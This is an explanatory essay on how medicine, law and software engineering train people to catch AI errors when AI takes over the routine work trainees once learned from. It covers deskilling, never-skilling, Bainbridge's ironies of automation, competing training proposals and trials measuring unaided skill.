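# Training people to catch AI errors when AI does the work trainees learn from

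## How professionals learned to judge work, and which of that work AI now does

Doctors, lawyers and software engineers learn much of their judgment on the job. They do a lot of ordinary work, more experienced colleagues correct it, and after some years they can tell good work from bad, including other people's. AI now does a growing share of that work. Hospitals, law firms and software companies rely on experienced people to catch AI errors, but those people learned how by doing the work themselves. It is unclear whether the professions can still train people to replace them.

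A *checker* is a person responsible for deciding whether a piece of AI work is right before anyone relies on it. A *routine case* is a common, usually easy piece of work of the kind seniors have traditionally given trainees.

### What trainees did, and what AI does of it

A junior doctor who sees a patient with chest pain has to write a list of possible causes, called a differential diagnosis. *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (Nguyen, 2026) cites a study of about 42.6 million visits to American emergency departments for chest pain. In that study, 5.1% of the visits ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, and more than half had a cause outside the heart. At those rates, a trainee who sees 200 such patients will see about ten with this dangerous condition and more than 100 whose pain comes from outside the heart. Writing the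 list each time teaches the trainee what acute coronary syndrome looks like and how often something else explains the same pain.

Nguyen describes a trainee who, before writing anything, asks an AI tool for the most likely diagnoses. Within seconds it returns a polished list with suggested tests. Some hospitals now build that step into the workflow. At Mass General Brigham, an AI agent takes the patient's history, drafts possible diagnoses and treatments, and sends a summary to the physician. About two-thirds of US doctors actively use OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, according to AInauten's *What happens when medical students rely on AI*, a 2026 summary of an opinion article by Simar Bajaj and Joseph Sakran, though that number is second-hand and probably rough. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, cites a survey of 508 dental students in which 67.4% were familiar with general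 AI tools and 53.7% felt that their course had prepared them inadequately. In another survey, of students and dentists, 64.7% named social media as their main source of knowledge about AI, and 3% named university teaching.

In a law firm the equivalent task is the research note. A partner asks whether a client can still enforce a clause after the contract has ended, and the junior finds the cases, reads them, works out which ones bind the court and writes an answer, noting its weak points. Juniors also did document review, sorting thousands of emails into relevant, irrelevant and privileged. The work was dull, but it taught them what ordinary business correspondence looks like, so they could recognise an unusual email. Software took over part of the sorting well before chatbots. A federal magistrate judge in New York approved computer-ranked review in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis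 Groupe*. Language models now draft research notes too. A 2025 Thomson Reuters survey of professional firms found that 26% of legal organisations were using generative AI, up from 14% a year earlier.

A new software engineer gets a small bug to fix, such as a date that displays wrongly for users in one time zone. The fix may be three lines long, but finding where they go can take a day of reading other people's code, guessing at the cause and testing the guess. Most of the learning happens during that search. A coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit files and run tests by itself, can often return a finished change in minutes. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and about half of the professionals used them daily.

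The legal and software figures are more than a year old, and AI use has probably risen since. They also count a lawyer who uses AI to tidy an email the same as one who uses it for research notes that juniors used to write. None of these surveys measures the share of trainees' routine cases that AI now does.

### How routine cases build judgment

The trainee first commits to an answer of their own, usually an awkward one, which gives a supervisor something to correct. Nguyen argues that a clinician takes ownership of a case at this point, and that trainees who skip this step become "fluent in editing but less practised in reasoning from scratch". The supervisor then gives feedback. A senior doctor crosses out a diagnosis and explains why the patient's age rules it out, or a code reviewer points to a case that the fix doesn't handle.

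The trainee then repeats the work with a slightly different patient or bug. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, describes how repetition changes the trainee's knowledge. Medical students first learn diseases as explicit statements. With practice, these turn into illness scripts, stored pictures of how a disease typically presents and develops, and then into recognition so rapid that the doctor no longer consults the category, which now determines which findings stand out. Variety matters because trainees have to tell similar conditions apart. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, points to memory research in which seeing neighbouring categories in contrast keeps them distinct.

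Trainees also learn from the easy cases what normal looks like. A radiologist who has read thousands of healthy chest X-rays notices a shadow partly because it breaks the pattern. In *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) worry mainly that early-career doctors who see fewer common presentations will not develop this pattern recognition. Trainees then need harder cases. The review *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2025) describes expertise as growing through progressively harder cases under supervision, a process that AI can interrupt by supplying the solutions.

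Repetition alone does not produce experts, and the psychologist Anders Ericsson gave the best-known account of why. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), which he wrote with Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer, compared violin students in Berlin. By the age of 18, the best had practised alone for about 7,400 hours on average, against about 3,400 for those training to be music teachers. Ericsson thought the practice that mattered was *deliberate practice*, meaning effortful work on a specific weakness, at a level just beyond what the learner can do, with feedback and the chance to try again. Most professional work falls short of that. A junior writes a research note because a client needs it, not because someone chose the task to fix the junior's weakness. Routine work comes close to deliberate practice when a supervisor picks the next case with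 the trainee in mind and goes through the result.

Later evidence has weakened the stronger versions of Ericsson's claim. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled the available studies in 2014 and found that accumulated practice explained 26% of the differences in performance in games and less than 1% in the professions. Ericsson replied that many of those studies had counted hours that did not meet his definition. If he was right, the number of hours or cases is a poor measure of what a professional learned, and the number of cases AI has taken away is a poor measure of what trainees lose. It matters a good deal how often someone used to correct the trainee's work on those cases.

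Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein studied when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career documenting how intuition fails, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that the available cues predict what happens, and the person needs long practice in it with rapid and clear feedback. Chess and firefighting largely meet these conditions, but picking stocks and forecasting politics years ahead do not, however experienced the forecaster. They added that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

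The three professions meet these conditions unevenly. An engineer can learn of a bug within seconds from a failing test, but may take years to find out that a design is bad. A lawyer may never see a contract clause tested in court. Kahneman noted in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that anaesthetists see the effects of their actions quickly, while radiologists seldom learn what they missed. When feedback from outcomes is slow or absent, trainees rely on their supervisor's corrections and pick up the supervisor's mistakes too. Apprenticeship therefore taught judgment unevenly, and any replacement should be compared with apprenticeship as it actually worked.

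### Why good work can hide a lack of learning

A trainee who produces better work this month has not necessarily learned more. In *Learning Versus Performance* (2015), Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork reviewed decades of experiments on this distinction. *Performance* is what an observer can see during practice or just after it. *Learning* is the lasting change that supports later recall and *transfer*, the use of a skill from training in real work. Learning can occur without a visible gain in performance. Rats that wandered through a maze with no reward seemed to learn nothing, yet once food appeared they soon ran it as well as rats that had received food there all along. Better performance can also accompany less learning. People who practise one movement many times before starting the next perform better during training than people who mix the movements up, but worse on a later test.

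Learners misjudge this too. In one experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork discuss, people studied paintings by a dozen artists, some grouped by artist and some shuffled. They learned to recognise an artist's style better when the paintings were shuffled, but most of them believed that grouping had helped them more.

Greengrass applies the distinction to AI. Conditions that make learning effortful can also make it last, so a good result with assistance is weak evidence that the doctor has learned anything from the case. A supervisor can't tell from finished work alone whether the doctor has learned, but can find out with an *unaided test*, which measures what a person can do with no AI available.

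### Four ways that skill can fail

*Deskilling* is losing a skill through lack of use. The usual example comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a study summarised by the Substack newsletter samirgrovermd, experienced doctors found adenomas in about 28% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI detection. After the clinics introduced it, the doctors found adenomas in about 22% of the procedures they did without AI. The study was observational, so something other than AI may account for part of the drop.

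*Never-skilling* means failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. The same newsletter describes a hypothetical trainee who does nearly all of their early colonoscopies with the detection system switched on. Unlike the experienced doctors, who learned to search before the software arrived, this trainee has no earlier skill to recover. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, reports that Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School and his colleagues divide the problem into three parts: the trainee may never learn to reason through the case, may not know when to trust an output and when to verify it, and may stop monitoring their own thinking. Cottingham adds that several papers warn of such risks but few data exist. Radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, a study of trust in AI, feared that residents with constant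 AI support would not develop diagnostic intuition, but they mostly described deskilling as a future concern.

A deskilled doctor and a never-skilled one may perform identically on a single unaided test. Greengrass proposes telling them apart by how quickly they improve with practice. People relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material, so the deskilled doctor should improve faster. Nobody has yet tested this on doctors who use AI. Greengrass also argues that senior doctors can be never-skilled in individual diseases. A consultant who meets an unfamiliar condition is a novice with that condition, and is likely to want the most help with it.

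*Mis-skilling* is learning an AI system's errors as if they were correct. Quinn gives the example of a student who learns from AI output a biased link between race or gender and a diagnosis, and then repeats it in their own reasoning. This requires the student to miss the error, which seems to be common. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. Greengrass counts it as mis-skilling when clinicians drop a correct judgment after bad AI advice. A single lapse fits better under *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. It becomes mis-skilling if the clinician later makes the same mistake without the AI.

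*False proficiency* is performance that looks competent with AI and fails without it. Greengrass's example comes from classroom teaching, where Bastani and colleagues found that students with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse once they lost it. He cautions that nobody has established the same effect for clinical decision tools.

The first three terms are recent, and the literature disagrees about where they come from. Abdulnour and colleagues defined all three in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 2025, citing an earlier source. Greengrass credits Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol with introducing them together, but their *Lancet* essay appeared later, on 18 October 2025. Pakenham-Walsh (2025) quotes the essay's definitions in an extract posted on a global health forum. Quinn credits a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article by Ke and colleagues with introducing never-skilling,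 which is also too late. Natali and colleagues, also in 2025, used "upskilling inhibition" for much the same thing as never-skilling.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The problem is much older than the vocabulary used to describe it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits, is usually considered the first full statement of it. Engineers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks come down to watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

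Taking over from an automatic system requires more skill than running the plant normally, because something has usually gone wrong and the operator must take unusual actions to fix it. But an operator who only watches gets no practice. Bainbridge argued that physical control skills decay, so that a once expert operator overshoots and makes the process oscillate. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people more easily recall what they use often. She held that such knowledge "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness", and that classroom teaching without practical exercises would not replace it, because trainees would have no framework for understanding what they heard.

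The people watching automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the greatest spending on training. Operators learn a plant by dealing with its alarms, and a reliable plant raises few of them.

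Bainbridge's point about knowledge applies most directly to professional work. A doctor, like a plant operator, has to know what the right answer would look like, and the former manual operators she described had learned this by running the plant. She also thought that no human could check a computer's decisions in real time, because the computer works faster and takes more factors into account. This applies less well to a lawyer reading an AI-written note, who can stop and spend an hour looking up the case if the firm allows the time. She also cited vigilance studies that found even highly motivated people cannot watch a nearly uneventful display attentively for more than about half an hour. That limit may or may not hold for someone approving AI-written code all afternoon.

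### Why someone still has to check

Under professional rules, a person remains responsible for work done with AI. Quinn notes that a clinician who uses AI in patient care is still responsible for the diagnosis. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association told lawyers that they must understand the limits of generative AI and verify its output as thoroughly as the task requires. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge had already fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented and then defending those citations. Most software engineers have no professional licence, and their duty to check comes from employers' review rules and from contracts.

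The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The high-risk class includes tools that help judges research the law and many AI medical devices, but it usually excludes a law firm's AI research assistant or a company's coding agent.

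Neither article specifies how an organisation should establish that an overseer is competent, or whether competence includes being able to do the work without AI. A hospital can satisfy the wording today by appointing a radiologist who trained before the software arrived, but in twenty years it will have to appoint someone who trained with the software.

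## Four views of what should happen to training

Doctors and lawyers disagree about how to train the next generation to check AI's work. Some want trainees to keep doing routine work that AI could do. Others would replace that work with exercises designed for learning, or have AI do the teaching. Some think trainees no longer need every skill their seniors have. A person can hold more than one of these views. For instance, Nan Liu of Duke-NUS helped write the *Nature Medicine* article that warned of never-skilling, and he is also hopeful about AI as a teacher.

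Almost everything written on the subject is opinion. Laurah Turner, an associate dean for AI at the University of Cincinnati College of Medicine, told Cottingham that no studies have yet compared the different ways of training with AI, and that "we just have sparks of signal".

### Keep trainees doing routine work

Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, defended routine legal work in a November 2026 speech. He said juniors gradually learn which cases matter by reading 50 of them, and learn more when a more experienced lawyer criticises their note in detail. Firms that give this work to AI become more efficient for now, but their future seniors may lack the experience to check its output. According to Legal Cheek's *The hidden cost of AI efficiency*, Sales worries less about a wrong answer than about people gradually losing the ability to recognise one. He proposed that some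 lawyers train without AI and learn to research, analyse and draft on their own.

Sales expects AI to reduce the number of lawyers that legal work requires. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports that he predicts a smaller, better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges who would supervise the AI. Firms would have fewer people to train but might have to spend more on each. Training a cadre is a more modest demand than keeping routine work for every junior, but it leaves open who would get in and who would pay for years of training that a competitor can skip.

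Sales also thinks that better AI makes the problem worse. People accept a machine's answers because they are usually right, so as the machine improves, automation bias grows and the person who should be checking the answers simply approves them. According to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*, he said that a firm which gets rid of expensive junior work may be more productive this year but will not develop its own people over the next ten years. Judges who stop researching, analysing and writing would lose their critical abilities too, and a legal system that depends on AI would take on any bias in the algorithms or their training data. But he also suggested that courts might let AI decide low-value civil disputes, especially where the parties agree, to cope with a flood of claims written with AI.

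Ke and colleagues make the medical version of the argument in *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Oakley, summarizing the article in *Never-Skilling* (2026), adds that false proficiency can hide the problem.

Ke and colleagues propose three phases of training, which The Next Web's *Never-skilling* summarises. Trainees first build competence without AI, then learn how sceptical to be of it, and only then start using the tools under supervision. Liu described the middle phase to Cottingham as structured exercises in which students find and correct the AI's errors. According to the article, there is no direct evidence from medical training. Its case is based on learning theory and early results outside medicine, such as a trial with software engineers. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, therefore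 calls it a risk model and a research agenda.

Other doctors want similar limits. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests hospitals should perhaps restrict trainees' access to AI tools until they have basic clinical competence, and should then track their skills over the years to catch never-skilling early. Keren, Desai and West, in *JAMA* (2026), and Bajaj and Sakran, in the *Guardian* (August 2026), also want trainees to keep doing the work themselves.

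In the Straits Times article *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), the physician Rachael Bedard writes that she is confident in her mastery of what doctors do, but less confident that she can keep up with a large and constantly changing body of facts. AI helps her with the facts, but it can also do some of the work her residents are still learning to do, which might harm their training.

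### The argument in four premises

These writers seldom set out their whole argument. It seems to rest on four premises:

1. To catch AI errors, a checker needs judgment that does not depend on the AI.
2. People acquire that judgment by doing routine cases.
3. AI is taking those cases away from trainees, and the learning goes with them.
4. Nothing else teaches what those cases taught.

If all four are true, the professions will run short of competent checkers as today's seniors retire, unless trainees keep doing work that AI could do faster.

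People who check AI's work need independent judgment partly because of how language models present their answers. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* describes how a model can give different answers to the same question, each in confident language, with no sign of how certain it is or which alternatives it considered. A model may also do better on stomach and bowel disease than on neurological complaints. A doctor can't tell from the answer alone whether to trust it, so they need something to compare it with, such as their own diagnosis. But this does not show that every checker must be able to do the whole job unaided, since a lawyer, for example, can catch an invented case by looking it up.

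Routine cases build judgment, at least when someone corrects the trainee's work, but it is unclear how many a trainee needs. Sales's 50 cases are an illustration, and none of these writers gives an evidence-based number. If ten well-corrected research notes teach as much as fifty hurried ones, a law firm could give most of its notes to AI and its juniors would lose little.

Whether AI takes away the cases trainees learn from depends on how employers set up the work. Nguyen warns about AI writing the first list of diagnoses *every time*. A hospital could adopt a *commit-first* rule, under which the trainee records an answer before seeing the AI's. The trainee would still practise coming up with diagnoses, and the AI would still save time on the write-up and follow-up tests.

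The claim that nothing can replace routine work is the weakest of the four, and even the people who want to keep that work do not seem to believe it entirely. Ke and colleagues include exercises in correcting AI errors, which no trainee did before AI. Sales wants some lawyers to train without AI, but a junior can research a question without AI even when no client is waiting for the answer. Both mainly defend the effort of working a case out for oneself. Trainees used to make that effort as a by-product of real work for patients and clients, which may or may not be the only good source of it.

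Keeping trainees away from AI also has disadvantages. Theo Zanos, who heads health AI at the hospital group Northwell Health, expects doctors who use AI to replace those who don't (Tanner 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). A trainee who spends several years without the tools will also be late in learning where they fail. The three-phase plan therefore delays AI rather than excluding it, but this only works if trainees can reach basic competence before the delay sets them back too far.

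### Replace accidental practice with designed practice

A 2026 article in the National Law Review argues that junior lawyers do not automatically learn from late-night proofreading, routine markups or assignments given without guidance. How much they learn depends largely on whether the firm pairs them with a senior lawyer who has the time and skill to teach, and on whether their matters leave room to learn. If that is right, defenders of the old apprenticeship are comparing AI with the experience of its luckier trainees.

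The article recommends that seniors and juniors use AI together. They define the task, pick reliable sources, assess what the tool produces and discuss what it missed. The junior checks the output against the source material and explains how each revision serves the client. The junior may see more legal reasoning this way than before, because a partner who drafts alone does most of this thinking silently. But if lawyers use AI to bypass the junior, they save time and the junior loses the chance to see how an experienced lawyer frames a problem. Clients have some influence here, since they can ask a law firm how AI fits into its training before they hire it.

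A second National Law Review article is about the time AI saves. Its writer had spoken on a panel at a 2026 forum held by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. If AI saves an hour that then goes to the next task, the firm is more efficient but the junior may have missed a lesson. The writer wants firms to spend some of that hour on feedback, earlier contact with clients, and simulation. AI could generate a fresh set of documents with planted privilege problems for the junior to find, such as an email containing legal advice that the client is entitled to withhold. It could also play opposing counsel in a practice argument. The writer says that not every junior's struggle before AI built judgment, and these exercises would replace the work that taught little.

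Supervision would change too. A partner who receives a research memo would ask what the associate asked the tool to do, how they checked the citations and whether they fully understand the result. The partner would learn more about the associate's judgment from the answers than from the memo, and the associate would learn that checking is part of the job. Abdulnour and colleagues have proposed a comparable routine for medicine. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* gives its name as DEFT-AI, for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement.

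The criticism of the old system is fair, but neither article offers evidence that the designed version works better, and both are written for firms and clients who would like efficiency and good training to go together. Routine work taught unevenly, but it is still not easy to replace. There was a lot of it, clients paid for it, and problems appeared in it at their natural rate. A junior who reviews ten thousand real emails learns how rare privileged ones can be in that kind of case, while an exercise with a planted problem in every tenth document teaches them to expect problems that often.

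Learning to check by checking is also circular. A junior who has never written a research note may not notice what an AI-written one leaves out, because nothing on the page shows that it is missing. The first of the two articles relies on the senior to point it out. This can work as long as the senior learned the job by doing the work themselves and reviews the memo with the junior instead of alone.

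### Have AI do the teaching

Some doctors think AI could teach better than routine work did. Liu told Cottingham that if teachers use AI deliberately, it can give students far more cases than any single hospital or school can, offer instant feedback and adapt to each student's level. Desai, Khan and Lomis make a similar argument in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2026).

Routine work was weak in all of these respects. Trainees saw whichever patients came in that month, and many never heard how their cases turned out. An AI tutor could draw on cases whose outcomes doctors have already established. It could tell a trainee within seconds that they had missed a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), then present three more patients whose breathlessness has different causes. This would be close to what Ericsson called deliberate practice. It would also suit small hospitals that see few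 examples of a dangerous condition.

Some of this already exists. *Generative artificial intelligence in medical education* cites a review that found 39 studies of virtual patients run by language models, mostly with conditions from internal medicine and mental health. Students practise asking questions, interpreting the answers and building a differential diagnosis. Andy Qiao, a fourth-year medical student at New York University, told Cottingham that practising psychiatric interviews with AI tools had made him less anxious before he met real patients. Natali and colleagues also see a use for AI tutors that adapt to the learner, although they stress that there is little systematic evidence on when AI erodes skill and in whom.

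Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de-skilling to up-skilling*, go further and argue that trainees can learn from AI during ordinary clinical work. The AI makes a suggestion, the doctor has to confirm or override it, and the outcome later shows who was right. They call this "micro-learning". For evidence they cite a study in which radiology residents made fewer scoring errors on chest X-rays when they used an AI tool. But the study measured how residents performed with the AI, so it doesn't show whether they would read X-rays better without it. Micro-learning also depends on the doctor thinking before confirming a suggestion, and someone who completes the process by agreeing every time may learn nothing.

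Oettl and colleagues also expect AI to free up time for clinical skills by taking over paperwork. The one trial they describe in detail modestly supports this. Among 238 doctors in 14 specialties, those who used one AI note-taking tool spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, while users of another showed no significant change. Doctors in both AI groups felt less exhausted. The results don't show whether anyone used the saved time for teaching.

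People in this debate often use "AI" for two different things. Monnerat separates AI that delivers answers from AI in a learning mode, which asks Socratic questions and gives feedback. Turner similarly told Cottingham that she sees deskilling when AI replaces mental effort, and signs of improvement when it works as a scaffold that demands effort. When teachers at Cincinnati complained that students were handing in ChatGPT's text for reflective assignments, she modified an AI coach to lead students through the reflection step by step, rather than banning AI. She is still reviewing the results.

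The distinction may explain why Liu warns of never-skilling but is still hopeful about AI teaching. He told Cottingham that students must show they can reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool. Turner brings AI in from the start, and her college has AI exercises from the first-year science courses through to clinical placements. Her team had its first application ready in the autumn of 2022.

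An AI tutor can't stop a tired student from opening a tool that simply gives the answer. If the hospital has also put an answer-giving assistant in the patient record, using it is quicker than working with the tutor. The tutor's instant feedback is also useful only when it is correct. A tutor that marks a right answer wrong will teach its error to every student who trusts it, causing mis-skilling on a larger scale than one careless supervisor could. Using cases with confirmed outcomes reduces this risk, but someone has to choose and verify the cases, and the people who do that at present learned medicine without AI.

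### Let some skills go

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that younger surgeons trained in laparoscopic and robotic methods would not know how to open a patient up when something went wrong. In laparoscopic surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts with a camera and long instruments instead of opening the abdomen. Tanner quotes him as saying, "Now, 15, 20 years later, they don't need to open the belly." The technology had advanced enough for surgeons to treat many of those complications without open surgery.

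His comparison does show that a profession can stop relying on a fallback skill once it can handle the new method's failures with the new method itself. Requiring every surgeon to stay fully skilled at the old operation would have taken training time away from the new one.

It is less clear that the same will happen with diagnosis or legal research. A laparoscopic surgeon still performs the operation, and every patient gives them practice in anatomy, handling tissue and deciding what to do next. A trainee who reads an AI's list of diagnoses has not worked out the diagnosis themselves. Surgical complications also tend to be noticeable, through bleeding or a falling blood pressure, while a wrong diagnosis in a fluent paragraph can look just like a right one. Surgeons still open the abdomen for some patients, such as those bleeding heavily from an injury, so hospitals have to keep teaching some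 surgeons to do it. During the 15 or 20 years that Chehade describes, older surgeons who had trained in open surgery were available to help. He added that the profession has to work towards these solutions. At the same meeting, Eric Poon of Duke Health was less relaxed, saying that everybody is already uncomfortable when the AI is not there.

Oettl and colleagues prefer the comparison with pocket calculators, which freed mathematicians to work on harder problems. They think deskilling becomes a legitimate worry only once AI does a medical task entirely by itself, which they consider far off. Yet they also describe never-skilling as the greater long-term threat to medical education, so their optimism is mainly about doctors who already have the skill. An editorial in *npj Digital Medicine*, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), agrees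 that the old fears about calculators were unfounded, but reports doubts about the analogy because AI is moving into judgment and interpretation. The editorial also credits schools with adapting in ways that preserved students' core skills. Children kept learning arithmetic, which is roughly what Sales wants for law. Calculators also differ from AI because they are right whenever the user presses the right keys, so users don't need the skill to catch their mistakes.

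A narrower proposal is to stop teaching some kinds of knowledge and teach others more thoroughly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* argues that memorising typical disease patterns is less useful to students now that language models are good at matching symptoms to them. It proposes that medical schools spend the time on how diseases work in the body, so that doctors can judge whether an AI's diagnosis is physiologically plausible. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* also sees doctors' core competence moving from memorising to validating, but lists never-skilling and mis-skilling as other possible outcomes. But a wrong diagnosis is often physiologically plausible. A strained muscle and a blocked artery can both explain chest pain, and experienced doctors tell them apart partly by recognising patterns they have seen many times.

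Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls is head of civil justice in England and Wales, takes a milder position on legal training. In an April 2026 speech to law teachers, *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, he predicted that legal research would take up less of a lawyer's work while analysis and strategy would remain. In his view, students would still have to understand contract, tort, crime and other basic subjects, partly so that they could explain a machine's conclusions to clients. He conceded that it will be hard to teach analysis when AI does much of the groundwork, but said he was "sure we will find ways around that problem", without suggesting any.

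In the same speech, Vos observed that clients increasingly bring lawyers an answer from AI and want them to confirm it for less than they would once have paid for the advice. If that continues, checking will become a large part of what lawyers sell. Law firms are already recruiting less because of this change, he said, so fewer juniors will learn to do it.

### Could AI check AI?

Some people doubt that the human checker has much of a future. The legal futurist Richard Susskind argues that lawyers are wrong to think the need for human judgment will stop AI from taking on most of their role, as Rose (2026) reports in *Susskind*. In medicine, a *JAMA* essay of 14 August 2026 considered whether autonomous AI will outperform doctors who use AI. Its answer was "quite possibly", at least in some parts of health care, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by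 2030* (2026). The trade magazine Medical Economics highlights the essay's suggestion that doctors who oversee AI might make care worse.

If doctors overrule correct AI answers more often than they correct wrong ones, training more human checkers would harm patients, and a hospital would do better to have a second AI system review the first. Software companies already run automated tests and AI reviewers on AI-written code. A machine reviewer costs little and checks every line with the same consistency throughout the day, so anyone who thinks human checking is irreplaceable has to show that people do it well. Oettl and colleagues point to a review in which humans and AI together did better than either alone, so the evidence is mixed, and the answer may well differ between tasks.

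The usual reply is that someone must still know when the checking has failed. Suppose an AI system gets 20 answers in 1,000 wrong, and a second system catches nine errors out of ten. If the second system misses errors at random, about two of the 20 get through. But if both systems learned from similar data and share a blind spot that covers half of the errors, the second system misses all ten of those and one of the other ten, so 11 get through. The two systems agree on all 11, and nobody who looks only at their outputs can tell the second situation from the first. To find out, a person has to establish the right answers for a sample of cases by some other means.

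Having a human give final approval does not guarantee this. In a later speech, Vos himself said that a judge who receives 1,000 machine recommendations will end up approving them under pressure of time and money, according to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026). A judge who signs 1,000 decisions in a week is legally responsible for all of them but has checked very few. Vos would let parties choose a machine's decision, with free and informed consent, but opposed imposing one on them.

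John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objected to the *JAMA* essay on other grounds, saying that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and needs human judgment and intuition. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* adds that liability rules generally assume that a doctor exercises independent judgment when using AI. This makes it unlikely that hospitals will remove the doctor soon, but the rules can change, and they do not improve the doctor's judgment.

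The reply about failed checking is stronger than the legal one, though it justifies less training than either Sales's opponents or his supporters might expect. A hospital could audit its AI systems with a few excellent diagnosticians and some good statisticians, a group close to Sales's expert cadre. Someone would still have to train the cadre, and its members would need enough cases of their own to recognize the right answer when the AI systems all give the same wrong one.

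### Where the views part

Each premise of the argument for routine work faces a different challenge, and evidence could help resolve each one.

| Premise | Who challenges it | The question between them |
|---|---|---|
| A checker needs judgment that does not depend on the AI | People who would let some skills go, or have AI check AI | What does checking require, and can someone who could not do the work unaided still catch the errors? |
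| People acquire that judgment by doing routine cases | People who prefer designed exercises or AI tutors | Does skill from simulated cases transfer to real work? |
| AI is taking those cases away, and the learning goes with them | People who think trainees can learn while using AI | What does AI do to learning, as an unaided test would measure it? |
| Nothing else teaches what those cases taught | People who would redesign training, including some who want limits on AI | Does *AI-off practice*, meaning work done deliberately without AI, build the skill? Can firms and hospitals rebuild apprenticeship, and who will pay? |

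If people who cannot do the work themselves turn out to be good at catching AI errors, it matters much less that trainees do fewer routine cases. If they turn out to be bad at it, and trainees also learn less when AI does the work, the professions will need simulation, practice without AI or a new kind of apprenticeship to succeed before the people who trained without AI retire.

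## Do trainees learn less when AI does the work?

People who want trainees to keep doing routine cases assume that trainees learn less when AI does the work. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to do a task with or without AI, then giving everyone the same test without it. At least ten trials have used roughly this design. Some found large losses in learning, and a few found gains. People who had the AI produce answers for them usually did worst.

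Most research on AI and professional work does not test how well people later perform without AI. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), by Daniel Schwarcz, J. J. Prescott and colleagues, law students did six legal tasks with and without AI. They were 50% to 130% more productive with AI on five of the tasks, according to *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta. Oettl and colleagues cite Savardi and colleagues (2025), a study of eight radiology residents and 150 chest X-rays, for "micro-learning", but that study did not test later unaided skill either.

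*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) defines learning as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is what a person can do unaided before a period of using AI and K₁ is what they can do unaided afterward. Many trials measure only K₁, because random assignment should make the groups roughly equal in K₀.

### Engineers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to learn a Python library that none of them knew. The library handles asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a server's reply. Half had an AI assistant that would write the code on request, and the others wrote it themselves. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

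The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though summaries often report it as "17% lower". It equals 0.74 standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing such studies, so an average member of the AI group would have scored below about three-quarters of the engineers who worked without AI. The AI group also didn't finish significantly faster, so on average they learned less and saved little time.

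The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which asked the engineers to recognise that a piece of code was wrong and explain why. People who review AI-written code need this skill. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without AI learned it by making mistakes. Those engineers ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

Quiz scores varied widely within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant from screen recordings. In three of them, engineers averaged below 40% on the quiz. Some of these engineers had the AI write everything, some did part of the work and gradually handed over the rest, and others wrote code but relied on the AI to debug it.

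Engineers who used AI in one of the other three ways averaged 65% or more, close to the scores of the engineers who had no AI. A couple of them let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code. Some asked for an explanation along with each piece of code. The largest of the three groups asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and fixed their own errors. On average, only the engineers who delegated everything finished sooner than this group.

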